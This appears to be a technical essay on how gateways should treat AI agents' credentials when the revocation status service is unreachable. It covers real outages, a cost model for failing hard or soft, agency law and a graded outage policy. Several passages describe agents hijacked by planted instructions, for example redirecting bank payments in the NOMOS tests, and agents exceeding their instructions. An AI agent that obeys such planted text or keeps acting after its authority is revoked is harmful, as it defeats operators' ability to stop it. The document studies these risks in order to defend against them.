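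Google then promised to rebuild Service Control so that it "fails open" and can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. Failing open is easy to defend for quotas, because a customer who exceeds a usage limit for an hour does little harm. The report does not say whether the promise also covers authorization checks, where failing open could let in a revoked agent.

Cloudflare's outage began three minutes after Google's and lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) traces it to a failure at an unnamed storage provider. According to Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), the company had moved to a single provider earlier that year, knowing that this added risk.

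The lost storage held login policies and user identities for Access, the product that controls who can open a company's internal applications. Access is "designed to fail closed" when it cannot fetch this information, so it refused every login that depended on a person's identity. Logins with a program's service token still worked, so an agent with its own token could get in, but one that relied on an engineer's login could not.

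The outage also disabled the emergency override for disconnecting WARP, the Cloudflare program that companies use to send laptops' traffic through security checks. The override depended on the same storage. An emergency route around a fail-hard verifier should not share a point of failure with it.

Cloudflare did fail soft in one product, Turnstile, which gives a website's visitors a token if they pass a test meant to keep out bots. Cloudflare normally checks that each token is used only once, but engineers switched off that check so that it would not block real visitors. An attacker could then have used the same token repeatedly, though a bot still had to pass the test to get one.

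Afterwards, Cloudflare set out to stop depending on any single storage provider and to bring services back in stages after a failure. It announced no plan to make Access fail soft. But 77 minutes into the outage, its web gateway engineers had begun adapting identity-based rules to work in a reduced form. Other operators are likely to feel the same pressure during a long outage, and they will choose better if they decide beforehand which checks they can do without.

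### Identity services since then

Smaller failures are common. Google Cloud's *Service Health* lists 28 incidents between 2021 and 2025 that affected the company's identity and access service. The shortest lasted 13 minutes, and the median was about three hours. Many were limited to one region or function, so they would not have stopped every check. Still, a gateway that kept each status reply for up to 30 minutes would have outlasted only three of the 28. Google Cloud (2026) describes a later incident that lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes in its Oregon region on 20 August 2026.

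Companies that specialise in logins had outages in 2026 too. Auth0's *Elevated Errors on Public Cloud Environments* (2026) reports that a mistaken change to its domain name settings disrupted six production environments in April. In November, a partial outage in the United States affected logins by programs as well as people, according to outages.live's *Auth0* (2026).

AI companies' login systems also fail. People using Claude Code could not sign in or renew a sign-in for about three hours on 11 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). Programs calling Anthropic's models through its API were unaffected.

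OpenAI had a similar failure for about an hour in August 2025. Its *Incident Summary* (2025) says engineers restored service partly by extending token lifetimes. This restores access, but where verifiers check only the expiry time, it also keeps every revoked token usable for longer.

### How one outage stops every agent

A status service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If a company has 500 agents that depend on it, and all their verifiers fail hard, the agents all lose the same nine hours. That is much more disruptive than each agent losing a different nine hours. In that case, the company would have, on average, only one agent idle half the time.

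This also makes the service a good target. If an hour of each agent's work is worth $40, an attacker who keeps the service down for two and a half hours costs the company $50,000. Without a shared service, the attacker would have to disrupt the agents or their tools one by one.

Retries can make an outage last longer. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an example from February 2026. Microsoft had mistakenly cut off access to storage that virtual machines needed. When engineers restored access, a backlog of waiting operations resumed at once and overwhelmed the managed-identity service in East US, which issues tokens to customers' programs so that they don't have to store keys. Azure then redirected the retries to West US and overloaded the service there too.

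Engineers added capacity twice, but the retries kept exceeding it. The service recovered only after they cut off all its traffic and gradually restored it. For about six hours, customers in the two regions could have trouble getting tokens. The affected products included Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents. In this outage the issuer failed, so an agent would have had to stop once its token expired.

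Retries can also mislead the people trying to fix the problem. Clerk (2026), which runs logins for other companies' software, had an outage on 19 February during which one customer's traffic rose sharply. Engineers suspected that customer and blocked its traffic, but this did not help. They took 18 minutes to find that the customer's software was retrying requests that had failed because of a fault at Clerk. Clerk's system had not switched automatically to a backup because the main database was still technically online. Clerk's *Postmortem* (2026) says the company moved most of its engineers to reliability work after another outage in March.

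The usual remedy is randomized exponential backoff. A program waits longer after each failed attempt, perhaps one second, then two, then four, and adds a random delay so that thousands of programs don't retry at the same moment. Google admitted that Service Control lacked this. An agent needs backoff in its software because the model may also retry, in addition to the software's automatic retries.

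A badly designed health check caused similar trouble for Microsoft on 29 September 2026. The outage lasted nearly six hours and affected Foundry Agent Service, Microsoft's product for running agents. Microsoft explains that each copy of a backend program had to reach a database to count as healthy. When heavy traffic used up the available connections, copies failed this test even though the database was fine. They then restarted automatically, which left fewer to handle the load. Service began to recover once engineers removed the database from the test.

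### Outages that block the revocation itself

Failing hard leaves plenty of evidence, because customers complain and error rates rise. When a verifier fails soft and accepts a revoked agent, the call succeeds, and nobody may notice until later. Outage reports are therefore much better evidence of the harm from failing hard than from failing soft.

Some systems deliberately keep old sessions going. Virtualization Review (2026) describes a backup service for Microsoft's Entra ID that should keep sessions from the last three days working when the main service is down. Administrators can't change group memberships during the outage, even to limit what an agent may do.

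An outage can also prevent the operator from revoking a permission. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management gives people powerful roles for a limited time. On 22 December 2025 it returned errors for more than ten hours, and Microsoft says requests to end a role early were among those that could fail. Roles still expired on time. If an issuer cannot record a revocation, its status service may keep reporting the credential as valid. Failing hard does not help then, because the verifier still gets an answer, and the operator has to rely on the expiry time.

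### An illustrative decision rule

A simple model can compare the harm from each rule. Let C be the harm from refusing a legitimate action, H the harm from allowing an action by a revoked agent, and p the probability that the credential is revoked, given that the status service has not answered.

If the verifier accepts, the expected loss is pH. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Accepting is cheaper when

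pH < (1 − p)C, which means p < C/(C + H)

The verifier therefore needs an estimate of p, which depends on why the answer is missing. Let r be the share of presented credentials that are revoked. Let f be the chance that a check on a valid credential gets no answer, and b the same chance for a revoked one. By Bayes' rule,

p = rb / (rb + (1 − r)f)

Suppose that 0.1% of credentials are revoked and 0.1% of checks fail at random. Of a million calls, 1,000 use a revoked credential and 999,000 use a valid one. Checks fail for one of the revoked credentials and 999 of the valid ones, so p is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. This is the same as the share of all credentials that are revoked, so a failed check gives the verifier no evidence about whether the credential is revoked.

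If everyone who misuses a revoked credential blocks the check, the checks on all 1,000 revoked credentials go unanswered, along with those on the same 999 valid ones. This raises p to about 50%.

Reading a file has a C of $5 and an H of $50, so the threshold is 5/55, or 9.1%. Deploying software has a C of $200 and an H of $1,000,000, so the threshold is 0.02%. The dollar amounts are invented, as are the two rates of 0.1%.

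| Action | Cause of silence | p | Expected loss if accepted | Expected loss if refused | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Random | 0.1% | $0.05 | $5 | Accept |
| Read a file | Deliberate blocking | 50% | $25 | $2.50 | Refuse |
| Deploy software | Random | 0.1% | $1,000 | $200 | Refuse |
| Deploy software | Deliberate blocking | 50% | $500,000 | $100 | Refuse |

The verifier should refuse the deployment whether the revocation check goes unanswered by chance or because someone blocked it, since even the ordinary share of revoked credentials is five times the deployment's threshold. It should allow the read only if the check went unanswered by chance.

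For the read, the choice between accepting and refusing depends heavily on how many of the people misusing revoked credentials can block the check. Accepting the read does less harm than refusing it as long as no more than about 10% of them can. That assumption may be reasonable if the operator's gateway runs on a separate host, but not if it shares a machine with the agent.

The more reliable the status service is, the more strongly a failed check suggests misuse. If only 0.01% of checks failed at random and misusers always blocked them, p would be about 91% rather than 50%. At the 1.7% failure rate that Chung and colleagues measured for certificate responders, p would be about 5.6%, and under the model, accepting the read would be the better choice even though every misuser blocked the check. An operator who improves the service therefore has more reason to fail hard, and failing hard will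 also refuse fewer legitimate agents.

The share of revoked credentials can change suddenly. After Heartbleed, it exceeded 8% for web certificates. At that level, even random silence would bring p close to the 9.1% threshold for the read, so an operator who has just revoked many tokens after a theft should be much less willing to fail soft.

A gateway can sometimes tell whether a failed check is part of a general outage. If checks on all credentials fail together, the failure is no evidence about any particular credential, and p stays near 0.1%. If checks fail for only one agent, somebody may be blocking them. But a thief may have caused the general outage or waited for it, and a thief who calls repeatedly raises the share of calls that use a revoked credential.

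### What the model omits

The model treats each refusal separately, but during an outage a fail-hard verifier refuses everyone at once. The $200 cost of refusing a deployment may assume that an engineer can do it by hand, which works for a few agents but not for 500. If the shortage of engineers raised the cost to $2,000 per deployment, the threshold would rise to 0.2%, and the deployment would be allowed if the silence were random. But a verifier that fails soft in a general outage also admits every revoked agent at once.

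The comparison also covers only one action at a time. If each of an agent's 1,000 reads added the same cost and harm, both sides would grow by the same factor and the answer would not change. But refusing all 1,000 reads might cost only $5, because the engineer waits once, while a thief could take 1,000 different files and do $50,000 of harm. The threshold for the whole series would then be 0.01%, so the verifier should refuse the series even when the silence is random.

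The harm is uncertain. The model uses only the average harm, H, but a rare disaster can dominate that average. If one read in a thousand exposed a file worth $1 million to a competitor, H would rise from $50 to about $1,050, and the threshold for reading would fall from 9.1% to under 0.5%. PocketOS did not know that its token could delete storage volumes, so its founder could hardly have estimated H correctly. A company that could not survive the worst case should give that case more weight than the average does.

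For these reasons, the thresholds are too uncertain for a verifier to calculate on each call, and the model is more useful for sorting actions into groups. The two thresholds in the example differ by a factor of about 450, so moderate errors in the estimated costs would not make the deployment look as safe to allow as the read.

### Who bears the loss

The party that chooses the rule may suffer little of the harm from either one. When Service Control crashed, it disrupted Ventrata's web checkouts and payments, although Ventrata had no say in how Google's check behaved. A code-hosting site's customer suffers most of the harm if the site fails soft and a thief downloads the customer's repository, and loses the agent's work if the site fails hard. A tool's owner that considers only its own losses could choose either rule for poor reasons, so customers should find out which rule applies and negotiate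 over it where they can.

A company will find it hard to blame its agent for harm the agent causes. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The proposal draws on cases from several common-law countries to argue that agents have exceeded their instructions often enough to make such harm foreseeable, even if nobody could predict exactly what a particular agent would do. It concludes that a responsible director could not approve an agent whose authority cannot be revoked.

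That argument rests on the law of negligence, under which courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm it could prevent. This resembles the comparison between C and H. A company that let an agent deploy software without a status reply would need to explain why waiting was too great a burden. It is still an open question whether deployers should instead face strict liability and pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

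Contracts raise a different problem because, under the common law of agency, a principal (the person or company for whom an agent acts) can remain bound by the agent's deals after withdrawing the agent's authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) explains that ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as an outsider who dealt with the agent can reasonably believe that the agent is still authorized.

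In the English case of *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had let a tradesman believe that his wife could buy goods on his account. He then became insane, which ended her authority, but she kept ordering from the tradesman, who did not know of the change. The court held the husband liable for the goods.

These rules developed for human agents, and courts may not apply them to software in the same way. Courts might instead treat an AI agent's order as the company's own act, which would have a similar result. Suppose a company's AI agent regularly orders laptops from a supplier. The company revokes the agent's token at 10:00, but the supplier's gateway cannot reach the status service, fails soft, and accepts an order for 20 laptops at 10:05. If nobody has told the supplier about the revocation, the company may well have to pay.

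The supplier's position is weaker if its contract requires a successful status check before each order, because without one the supplier knows it lacks the evidence it agreed to obtain. A thief's order is different because the company never presented the thief as its agent, though a contract might still make the company responsible for whatever anyone does with its credentials.

Notice can therefore matter even if it does not stop the agent. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and Zhang, a receiver acknowledged a revocation while its gateways kept accepting the revoked permission. If the supplier ran that receiver, the company could use the acknowledgement as evidence that the supplier had notice before it accepted the order. An operator who revokes a purchasing agent's permission should also tell its regular suppliers directly, through a channel that does not depend on the status service, and keep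 their replies.

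## Rules that depend on the action

When a status check fails, a gateway still has the name and arguments of the tool the agent is calling, the time of the last successful check, and a record of what the agent has done since. It can therefore apply different rules to different actions.

### Rules between refusing and accepting

One option is to rely on a stored "valid" reply, as described earlier, but with a different maximum age for each action. The limit might be 30 minutes for reading a file and zero for a deployment, so a deployment would always need a fresh reply. A single limit for everything would have to be short enough for the most dangerous action, and the gateway would then block many harmless actions.

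A grace period lets the agent continue after its status information goes stale, and a cap on spending or actions limits the harm it can do in that time. The gateway subtracts each payment from the remaining allowance before forwarding the payment, and refuses the agent when the allowance or the grace period runs out. With a cap of $100, a revoked agent can spend no more than $100 in the grace period, however fast it works. The gateway can safely restore the allowance after the next "valid" reply, which shows that nobody had revoked the token.

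Separate caps can still add up to a large sum, since 500 agents with $100 each can spend $50,000. The operator could instead cap all the agents together at $1,000 and divide that in advance among five gateways. No gateway would then need to reach a shared counter during an outage, but a busy one might use up its $200 while a quiet one still had money left.

In read-only mode, the gateway allows calls that change nothing and refuses the rest. A tool's name is often not enough to tell them apart. A database tool that accepts any command can read a table or delete it, so the safest method is for the gateway to switch the agent to a database account that can only read.

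The gateway can also hold an action until the status service returns. It stores the exact request and gives the agent a reference number for checking on it later. When the service is back, the gateway checks the token and whether the circumstances behind the request have changed. It carries out the request if both checks pass and discards it otherwise. Without the second check, a deployment prepared at 09:56 could run at 10:20 and overwrite a newer release. Holding works badly when the agent needs the result before it can take its next step.

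The gateway can also ask a person to approve the action. That person should be able to find out whether the operator has revoked the token without using the status service, for example by phoning the operator. Judging only whether the deployment looks sensible does not replace the missing check. The approval should cover one exact action and expire within minutes, and the gateway should never treat silence as consent. The approver also needs a login that works during the outage, unlike Cloudflare's emergency override.

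For unfinished work, the gateway can allow only steps that bring the system to a safe state. Before making a risky change, the agent registers the step that would undo the change, and the gateway stores that step while the status service is still working. During an outage, the gateway allows that exact step once. The agent must not choose the step during the outage, because an attacker who controls the agent could describe any action as a repair.

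### A policy for the software-maintenance agent

These rules can be combined into a complete policy for the agent in the earlier example. The gateway checks each active token with the status service every minute, and again before any deployment, deletion, change of permissions or new delegation. While the service is working, a revocation therefore stops those four kinds of action immediately and all others within a minute.

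The table sets out what the gateway does when a query fails.

| Action | Oldest status accepted | Limit while checks fail | Outside these limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the assigned repository | 30 minutes | 100 files, excluding stored passwords and keys | Refuse |
| Propose a code change | 10 minutes | 3 proposals, with automatic tests switched off | Hold |
| Restore the previous release | 30 minutes | Once, within 30 minutes of the agent's own deployment | Ask the on-call engineer |
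| Deploy new code | Fresh reply only | Not allowed | Hold, and ask the on-call engineer |
| Delete data, change permissions or delegate | Fresh reply only | Not allowed | Refuse |
| Anything else | Fresh reply only | Not allowed | Refuse |

Some general rules apply to every action:

- The gateway refuses a token that has expired, that the status service has ever reported as inactive, or that the operator has blocked by hand at the gateway.
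- If checks fail for this token but succeed for others, the gateway refuses all of the agent's actions and alerts the operator, because somebody may be blocking the check.
- The agent can always ask about a held request or send the operator a message.
- The gateway discards held requests when the token expires.

The numbers are illustrative. An operator could set the file limit from logs of what the agent normally reads in half an hour. They could sort the actions into groups with a decision rule like the one in the previous section. The gateway should count files rather than calls, because a single call can copy a whole repository.

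Proposing a change can do harm even though a person has to accept it before it reaches customers. Many code-hosting sites automatically test each proposal by running the new code, sometimes on a machine that holds passwords. The policy therefore switches these tests off during an outage.

### The policy during the outage

The status service is again unreachable from 09:55 to 10:20, and the gateway's last successful query was at 09:54. At 09:50 the agent deployed a release that turns out to be faulty, after registering the previous release as the rollback target. The table compares an ordinary morning with one on which a planted instruction takes over the agent and the operator revokes its token at 10:00.

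| Time | Event | Operator revokes at 10:00 | Nobody revokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:55 | Checks fail for every agent | The outage limits begin | The outage limits begin |
| 09:58 | The agent asks to restore the previous release | The gateway allows it | The gateway allows it |
| 10:00 | The operator acts, or does not | The issuer records the revocation, but the gateway does not learn of it | Nothing changes |
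| 10:04 | The status is 10 minutes old | The gateway holds any further proposals | The gateway holds any further proposals |
| 10:05 | The agent asks to deploy new code | The gateway holds it; the engineer phones the operator and declines | The gateway holds it; the engineer phones the operator, reviews the code and approves it at 10:12 |
| 10:20 | The service returns | The token is inactive, so the gateway discards held requests and refuses the agent | The token is valid, so the gateway lifts the limits and processes held requests |

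On the ordinary morning, customers have the faulty release for eight minutes. If the gateway had failed hard, they would have had it for 30 minutes unless a person with separate access stepped in. The corrected release goes out at 10:12. If the engineer had not answered, the gateway would have deployed it at 10:20, after confirming that production was still running the release restored at 09:58.

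On the other morning, the attacker's code never reaches customers. If the gateway had failed soft, the code would have been running from 10:05. The policy is still worse than failing hard in one respect, because the agent can read up to 100 files and make up to three proposals after the revocation. If some of those files are valuable enough, the operator should not allow any reads without a fresh reply.

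The operator could also have blocked the token by hand at the gateway at 10:00. This precaution takes little effort when one gateway protects many tools, and it does not depend on the status service.

If the outage had continued, reading would have stopped at 10:24 and everything else at 10:30, when the token expired.

Restoring an old release also carries a risk. If the agent had not already used this permission, an attacker could have used it until 10:20 to remove the 09:50 release and return customers to the software they were using at 09:49. That is usually tolerable, but not if the 09:50 release fixed a security hole, so the agent should not be able to register a rollback for a security fix.

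### Mistakes in judging harm

The policy requires the operator to judge in advance how dangerous each action is. PocketOS, for example, did not know that its token could delete storage volumes. The policy's last row would have stopped that deletion during an outage, provided the agent could reach the cloud provider only through the gateway.

Actions on the list can still cause harm that the operator did not expect. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe software that turns a company's written policy into rules, which a gateway applies to each tool call without a language model. They tested it on a simulated banking agent that encountered planted instructions. Across 288 pairings of a task with an attack, the gateway refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in eight pairings, the agent sent the planted payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

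The rules also blocked some legitimate work. When there was no attack, the agent's success rate on the banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. One task was to pay a bill stored in a file, but the account number appeared only in that file, so the gateway could not tell the payment from one an attacker had planted.

If the operator is too strict about an action during an outage, the agent has to wait, which is usually a small loss, but if the operator is too lenient, the harm can be as large as the limits allow. It therefore makes sense to start with a short list of permitted actions and add to it after reviewing what the gateway refused. The gateway's decision should also depend on the call's tool and arguments, not on the agent's explanation. The gateway that Yu and colleagues built follows a similar principle, since it takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

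### Reads that leak and small actions that add up

A call that changes nothing can still send information out. For example, an agent fetches a web page by sending its address, and it could include a password in that address, which the site's owner could then read. The example policy therefore lets the agent read only its assigned repository, and web pages fall under "anything else".

This helps against a misbehaving agent if the gateway controls every route by which the agent could send data out. It does much less against a thief, who receives the file directly. Stolen tokens are less of a concern if a token works only with a secret key that stays on the agent's machine. NIST recommends this kind of protection and says it can prevent many thefts from succeeding. An operator who uses it has a better case for allowing reads during an outage.

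Small payments need a limit on their total as well as on each one. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking an agent's tool calls before they run. The paper's sample credential allows up to $5,000 per payment, $25,000 a day and 60 calls a minute. The daily limit stops the agent after five payments of $5,000, whereas without it the agent could spend $300,000 in a minute.

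The sample refund policy in the same paper checks each refund only against the limit for a single payment. An operator who copied it would need to add a rule for the daily total, unless another part of the software already enforces one.

A daily total may also be too high for an outage. An agent that had spent nothing by 10:00 could spend the full $25,000 before the service returned at 10:20. The operator should set a separate, smaller allowance for outages.

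### Approvals given too easily

NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests develop "consent fatigue" and click "allow" just so the work can continue. Attackers already exploit this by sending login prompts one after another until the victim accepts one.

An outage makes the problem worse, because many agents may need approval at the same time. An engineer who takes two minutes over each request can review about 12 in 25 minutes. With 500 agents waiting, most requests would stay on hold, or the engineer would stop reading them properly. A gateway can reduce the backlog by allowing each agent only one open request and putting urgent requests first, such as one to restore a working release.

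People can also approve some actions in advance, when they have more time. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to reduce consent fatigue. The example policy's registered way back could work like this if an engineer reviewed it before the deployment. If an operator doubts that engineers will phone to ask about a revocation, holding deployments until the service returns would be safer.

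### Rules that block their own remedy

A refusal rule can also block the step that would end the refusal. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract rules from a customer-service policy, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that performed the authentication, so no conversation could have continued. The model also required confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so an agent would have needed the customer's approval to look up a flight's status.

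Such errors were common enough to matter. NOMOS repaired or rejected 36.7% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% of the 53 for a retailer because they could not work as written. These figures include other faults, such as relying on information the tool does not receive. A more capable model made some of the same kinds of error. People who write rules by hand might make fewer, but the study did not measure this.

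An outage policy can easily have the same fault. A gateway that refuses every call may also refuse the agent's token renewal or the engineer's login to the approval page. To find such loops, the operator can list each condition that causes a refusal, identify the step that would clear it, and check that the gateway allows that step throughout the outage.

Some faults appear only when the rules are applied to real work. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions through their rules and found one rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to the tool it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly. An operator could do the same with a gateway's logs: mark every status check in a chosen half-hour as failed and see which calls the outage policy would refuse. This shows the policy's immediate effect, but not what the agents would have done after a refusal.

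### Microsoft's default

Microsoft already uses a rule that depends on the action. When Entra ID fails, its backup service extends existing sessions but refuses new ones. According to Microsoft, renewals of existing sessions make up more than 90% of logins, so most people can keep working.

Some access policies depend on facts that the backup service cannot look up during an outage, such as which groups a user belongs to or how risky a login seems. By default, it uses the facts recorded at the start of the session, which Microsoft describes as "assuming that the condition has not changed since the latest access". The service still refuses a user whose access was revoked earlier, if it was notified. But it makes no new checks of certificate revocation lists, and Microsoft advises administrators who need to act sooner to revoke the session itself.

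An administrator can switch this default off for a particular policy. The backup service then denies access whenever it cannot check one of the policy's conditions, which can block many more people than intended. For example, a strict policy might apply only to administrators. During an outage, the service cannot tell who is an administrator, so it refuses everyone who tries to use the application. Microsoft suggests naming individual users in the policy instead of groups. Any gateway with graded rules could have the same problem, so it should keep a local copy of all the information its outage rules need.

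Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether its backup service extends sessions that require a new login at set intervals. According to one page it does, but another lists this requirement among those the backup service does not support. The inconsistency matters to companies that use the requirement to shorten the lifetime of Entra ID's 28-hour tokens.

What happens to an agent during an outage also depends on its type of identity. The backup service covers Azure's managed identities but not service principals, which each company registers for itself. Two agents that do the same job could therefore behave differently in the same outage.

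### Other defaults and official guidance

The Open Agent Passport is stricter and denies a tool call if the authorization service or the policy is unavailable. An operator can choose to fail open during development or migration, and the audit log records that choice. The specification also allows a third decision, which sends the request to a person, but Uchibeke reports that the software had not implemented it as of March 2026. The project comes from a single company, APort Technologies, so it is an example of a cautious default but weak evidence of how most agents behave.

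The AWS best practice *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* recommends that operators give agents certificates, check them against revocation lists or through OCSP, and be able to cut off an affected agent within minutes. It gives no instruction for a check that cannot be completed. Software that follows the advice but fails soft could miss the cutoff target whenever the check is unavailable.

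On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidance for US federal agencies and their cloud providers on protecting tokens. The guidance also applies to automated services. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that it covers token lifetimes and revocation, and sets out separate duties for providers and customers.

The draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, December 2025) recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour, with shorter lifetimes for riskier resources, and suggests single-use tokens for high-risk applications. It requires providers to tell customers how they revoke tokens and how far the revocation reaches. However, its section on revocation has no rule for a verifier that cannot reach the status service.

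The draft also lets organisations adjust token lifetimes according to the protections they have, including revocation. In an outage, a provider that allows eight-hour tokens because it can revoke them quickly could no longer revoke them, but the tokens would remain valid for the rest of the eight hours. A provider that lengthens lifetimes for this reason should also set a maximum status age.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest two IETF drafts for faster revocation, the Token Status List and Global Token Revocation. The Token Status List recommends refusing a token when the verifier cannot fetch the list, but allows exceptions. NIST's August post on agents also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing permissions along a chain of people and agents and narrowing them at each step. This narrowing would reduce what a revoked agent could do during an outage, but a verifier would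 still need a rule for what to do when it receives no status reply.

### Gaps in the evidence

The studies described here test parts of a graded policy, but none shows that the whole policy would do less harm than failing hard. The NOMOS experiments measured how well rules for individual actions work when the gateway has the information it needs. Uchibeke measured the Open Agent Passport's speed and tested it against people trying to trick an agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang found that scheduling effort by risk did not reduce harm, but their experiment was about how revocations reach gateways, not which actions to allow.

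Microsoft's system has been in use since 2021, but its documentation gives no figures for how often the backup service extends a session that should have been revoked. Customers cannot simulate an outage to see what their own settings would do. Microsoft tests the backup service every month, but not for every customer each time.

An operator could get better evidence by running a test on a copy of the production system with harmless data. The operator would cut the gateway off from the status service for 25 minutes, both with and without a revocation, under each of the three policies: fail hard, fail soft and graded. The operator would then count the changes that revoked agents made, the legitimate tasks that agents finished, and the requests that engineers had to review. Some of the revoked agents should be following planted instructions, because a cooperative agent would make any policy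 look safer than it is.
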